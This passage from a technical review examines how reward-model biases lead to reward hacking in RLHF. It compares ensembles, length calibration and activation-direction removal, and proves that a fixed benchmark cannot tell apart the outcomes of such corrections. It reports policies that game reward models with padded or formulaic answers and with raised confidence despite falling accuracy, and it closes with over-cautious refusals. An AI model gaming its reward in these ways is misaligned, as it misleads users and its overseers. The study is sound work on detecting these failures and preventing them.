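| One | 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.1 | 91% | 5% |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.3 | 77% | 12% |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 80% | 11% |

Averaging also increases the share of the error that the models have in common. If each model's error is S + Z, where S is common to all the models and Z is the model's own, then ρ is the share of the variance that comes from S. At ρ = 0.5, S accounts for half of one model's error variance but 83% of the variance that remains after averaging five models. Length and style are likely sources of S, because models that learn from similar preferences tend to reward similar features. An ensemble's error may therefore be smaller than that of its members but easier to predict from the text.

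A developer cannot determine ρ by comparing the models' scores with one another, because shared errors and accurate tracking of quality both make the scores agree. Two models' scores correlate at 0.83 when the true reward has variance 1, the error variance is 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. With the same true reward, they also correlate at 0.83 when the error variance is 0.2 and the errors are independent.

### Ensembles against a gold model

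In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In one version, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble's five members were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

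"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" combines the scores of five reward models in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose one model overrates a bad response by 10 points and the other four correctly score it 0. The mean is 2 and the minimum is 0. The third rule, with λ = 0.5, gives 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6.

For best-of-n with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single proxy with clean labels, and about 75% higher with flipped labels. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization with either set of labels, but taking the mean did lead to it with flipped labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without a notable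 loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

The pattern fits large errors that only some members make. Independent normal errors do not explain it, because they would not have made the gold score fall. If errors are independent and follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error above x falls as x⁻³ for large x. Averaging five models makes such errors 25 times rarer, but their chance still falls as x⁻³. The minimum of the five scores is too high by more than x only if all five models overrate the response by more than x, and the chance of that falls as x⁻¹⁵.

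*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that an ensemble can help even when its members share most of their parameters. It put three output layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward rose and then fell under standard PPO, but held up better under PPO with this ensemble. Members of this kind can differ only in how they weigh the same internal features. A comparison summarized in *UMM-RM* (2025) found that ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member also had its own small adjustments inside the network (LoRA).

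### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles faithfully.

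The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points on any task. But when they were used to pick the best of the same 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, on both Reddit summaries and dialogue. Reinforcement learning on the Reddit task reduced the agreement between models further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

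Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, partly because they tended to overrate the same responses. So ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds did better than a single model.

(Combining the scores also required a fix for the constant that preference data leaves undetermined. If each model adds its own constant to a prompt's scores, a median or minimum across models is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.)

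Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. The dialogue policy overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

The two studies disagree largely because they count different things as error. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the truth, so any preference for long answers that the proxies learn from it counts as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and looked at what the policies wrote, so they could recognize a failure that all the reward models scored highly. Their automatic evaluation has a weaker form of the same problem, because the larger T5 model they used as a judge was trained on the same preferences.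 They therefore added a second judge, PaLM 2, that was not trained on them. However, the evidence on particular shared failures is mostly qualitative and does not give a value for ρ.

The earlier tests of surface features suggest which errors the reward models share. Nearly all the models favored bold, and all five that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging even in wrong answers, so averaging the models' scores would keep both biases. The models disagreed about emoji, so averaging would cancel some of that bias. An ensemble of Fein and colleagues' four newer, more accurate models would still penalize padding.

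### Disagreement about the size of a bias

Penalizing disagreement between members can limit even a bias they all share, if they disagree about its size. In the earlier length example, true reward is q + 0.2L − 0.3L² and the score is q + L, where L is length in standard deviations and q is quality apart from length. Optimizing that score raises true reward by at most 1.2 points.

Now replace the single model with an ensemble whose members score the response q + cL. The coefficient c averages 1, with standard deviation s across the members. The variance of their scores is s²L², so Coste and colleagues' third rule gives

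q + L − λs²L².

This score penalizes extreme length, although no individual member does. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.77, the penalty is about 0.3L². Average length then never rises by more than 1.7 standard deviations, and true reward keeps growing because q keeps growing. With s = 0.2, the penalty is only 0.02L², and the gain in true reward peaks at about 1.4 points and then falls. If the members agree exactly, there is no penalty, and the ensemble is no better than one model.

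### Subtracting what length explains

A bias that every model shares can still be subtracted if someone can identify the feature and estimate its effect. But only part of the effect may be error. In the earlier example, 0.2 of the 0.5-point bonus for length reflected real quality, so subtracting the full 0.5 would replace an error of +0.3 with one of −0.2.

Odin (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality while the reward model trains. Two output layers on the same network together learn to predict the labeller's choice, while training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers then discard the first output and optimize against the second. If longer responses to a prompt are better on average, a score with no correlation to length cannot reflect that. Odin's lower agreement with people in Bu and colleagues' tests may come from losing this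 information, or from annotators who share the bias toward length.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without any new labels or training. They assume that the score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score a large batch of responses and record each one's length in characters.
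2. For each length, fit a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. Refit several times, giving less weight to scores far from the line.
3. Subtract the fitted value at a response's length from its score.

The second step treats every trend in the scores as bias. This is right only if responses of different lengths are equally good on average, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. For cases where the assumption fails, they provide a constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract.

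Calibration raised the average RewardBench score across 33 reward models by 3.1 points, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. It also reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character raised the benchmark score by 2.2 points but left the average size of the correlation at 0.21.

Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for DPO training. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on FsfairX's original scores, its answers grew from 1,967 characters to 2,404. With calibrated scores they shrank to 1,867, and the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% with the original scores. Its average on eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, was 62.7 before DPO, 60.5 after training on the original scores and 61.9 after training on the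 calibrated ones. These averages don't depend on a judge's length bias, and they suggest that the original scores had rewarded something harmful and that calibration undid most of the damage. For gemma2-9b-it, the loss was larger and calibration recovered a smaller share of it.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. To remove length bias, they run the model on verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions and record the activation vector h at the last token of the final layer. The difference between the two groups' average vectors, scaled to length one, is the direction p. At scoring time they replace h with

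h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything along p. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, this subtracts α(w·p)(p·h) from it. The correction can therefore raise or lower the scores of long responses, depending on how the model uses the direction.

The results differ between models as this predicts. On RewardBench2, removing the length direction reduced DeBERTa's pooled correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized padding, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

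Removing the direction for hedging did not lower the reward models' average benchmark score, and it made their scoring of direct and hedged answers more sensible. They still scored the direct version higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but now scored the hedged version higher when they had ranked the plain answers wrongly.

The experiments on stated confidence show that a correction can go too far. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred confidence word and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but lowered it to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation stayed at 0.35 at α = 0.5 and fell to 0.13 at α = 1. Those directions evidently carried information about correctness as well as bias.

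For some biases, removal did not work well at any strength. Reducing a model's agreement with users who suggested a wrong answer also reduced its agreement with users who suggested the right one, or caused other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and useful signals share a direction in the activations. They think a preference for particular language models' styles is also hard to remove with a simple method, because it has several sources that vary with the prompt.

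*BiasReducer* found that the most influential features vary between reward models and datasets, so a correction fitted in one setting may not suit another. Fein and colleagues, for example, fitted a new length direction for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from mathematics questions. Other corrections at scoring time, such as the intervention Shinoda and colleagues propose, may have the same limitation.

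### What the corrections do under best-of-n

Huang and colleagues calibrate rewards using responses pooled from all prompts, but best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example of two factual answers and two essays, the shorter response to each prompt scored 0.2 points higher, but a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 0.28 points for every 50 words. Because the two responses to each prompt differ by 50 words, subtracting the line increases the shorter response's lead to 0.48 points, more than doubling the reward model's existing preference for short responses.

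Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They applied each correction to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied, then picked the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model. The table averages the results over the five models, ignoring the signs of the correlations.

| | No correction | Calibration | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
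| Correlation with length within a prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration cut the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, four of the five calibrated models favored shorter AlpacaEval responses, and all five favored longer GSM8K responses. In length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected model's choices, the calibrated model's choices won significantly more often than they lost for two reward models and significantly less often for two others.

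Removing a direction did better overall in these comparisons, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% for four reward models but 46.2% for the AllenAI model. On GSM8K, almost all of the average gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. The comparison favors this method because Fein and Lamparth, who are co-authors of both papers, were testing their own correction against a competing one, and because they ran calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each model. Calibration's larger gains in Huang and colleagues' experiments came from reward models with a strong preference for length, which most of these five lack.

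### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues also tested subtraction when training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using prompts from UltraFeedback and Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds for each value. They tested the policies on held-out questions and asked for a probability with each TriviaQA answer to measure calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

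| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended without changing multiple-choice accuracy. But at λ = 8 the policy was wrong more often on open questions and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Reinforcement learning by itself did not cause these changes, since they did not appear at λ = 0. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

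Suppressing one feature redirects optimization to another that the reward model also overrates, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. For example, a length penalty could push a model to drop hedges and sound more confident. Reward models already score hedged answers lower, and at λ = 8 the penalty subtracts another 0.8 points for a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which takes about ten tokens.

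Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them widened mostly because accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The penalty may instead have removed useful content, which would make this partly a case of overcorrection. They cite the stable MMLU score as evidence against a general loss of ability, but MMLU only requires choosing a letter, so the score could hold steady even if the penalty cut useful content from longer answers.

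There was also little length bias to correct. Training without the penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, under a cap of 256, and λ = 8 pushed them below their starting length. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment shows that subtracting a feature can do harm that measuring length would not detect, but it does not show how often this happens.

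### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, catch such failures from benchmark scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof uses a reward model that adds length, a second irrelevant feature (called confidence) and true reward. In the test set, all three are independent standard normal variables. The correction subtracts length exactly. Four base policies also give each variable a variance of 1, but they differ in how length correlates with the other two. Under KL-regularized training, rewarding length changes confidence and true reward by their correlation with length divided by β. Removing length from the score reverses those changes, which lowers them where the correlation is positive and raises them where it is negative.

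| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with true reward | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Better responses, but another feature moves |
| 0.5 | slightly positive | −0.5/β | slightly negative | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

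All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score computed from the test set is the same in each row. No refinement of the benchmark can distinguish the rows as long as it uses the same fixed responses.

The theorem depends on the test responses differing from what the base policy writes. If they come from the base policy, a developer who knows β can weight each one by exp(score/β) and estimate what the optimized policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues note that this estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy writes responses that the base policy rarely produces. The proof also shows only that a benchmark can fail to distinguish the outcomes. Benchmark scores may still be informative on average, as Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest. The rank correlation between accuracy and results in those experiments was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

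A developer who can measure true reward and has listed the irrelevant features can distinguish the outcomes by comparing policies optimized before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with all the evidence this requires. For five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. For another 12, the published results showed better policies after optimization but did not include changes in a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 had no measurements of true reward after optimization. The corrections with missing evidence may have worked, but a reader cannot tell whether they removed a bias or moved it to another feature.

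They recommend several checks for anyone who proposes a correction:

- Run best-of-n or a short training run with the corrected reward model, on at least two base policies from different model families.
- Report the change in quality together with changes in length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, using a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after, since a change in it affects training but not a ranking benchmark.
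- If quality falls, repeat the test with only part of the correction. A smaller dose will restore quality if the correction was merely too strong, but not if it removes something that readers value.

These checks can rule out only that the error has moved to another feature on the list. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues, published in 2025, in which win rates still fell late in training when PPO was used with a length penalty. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, which measurements of length, confidence and agreement could easily miss.
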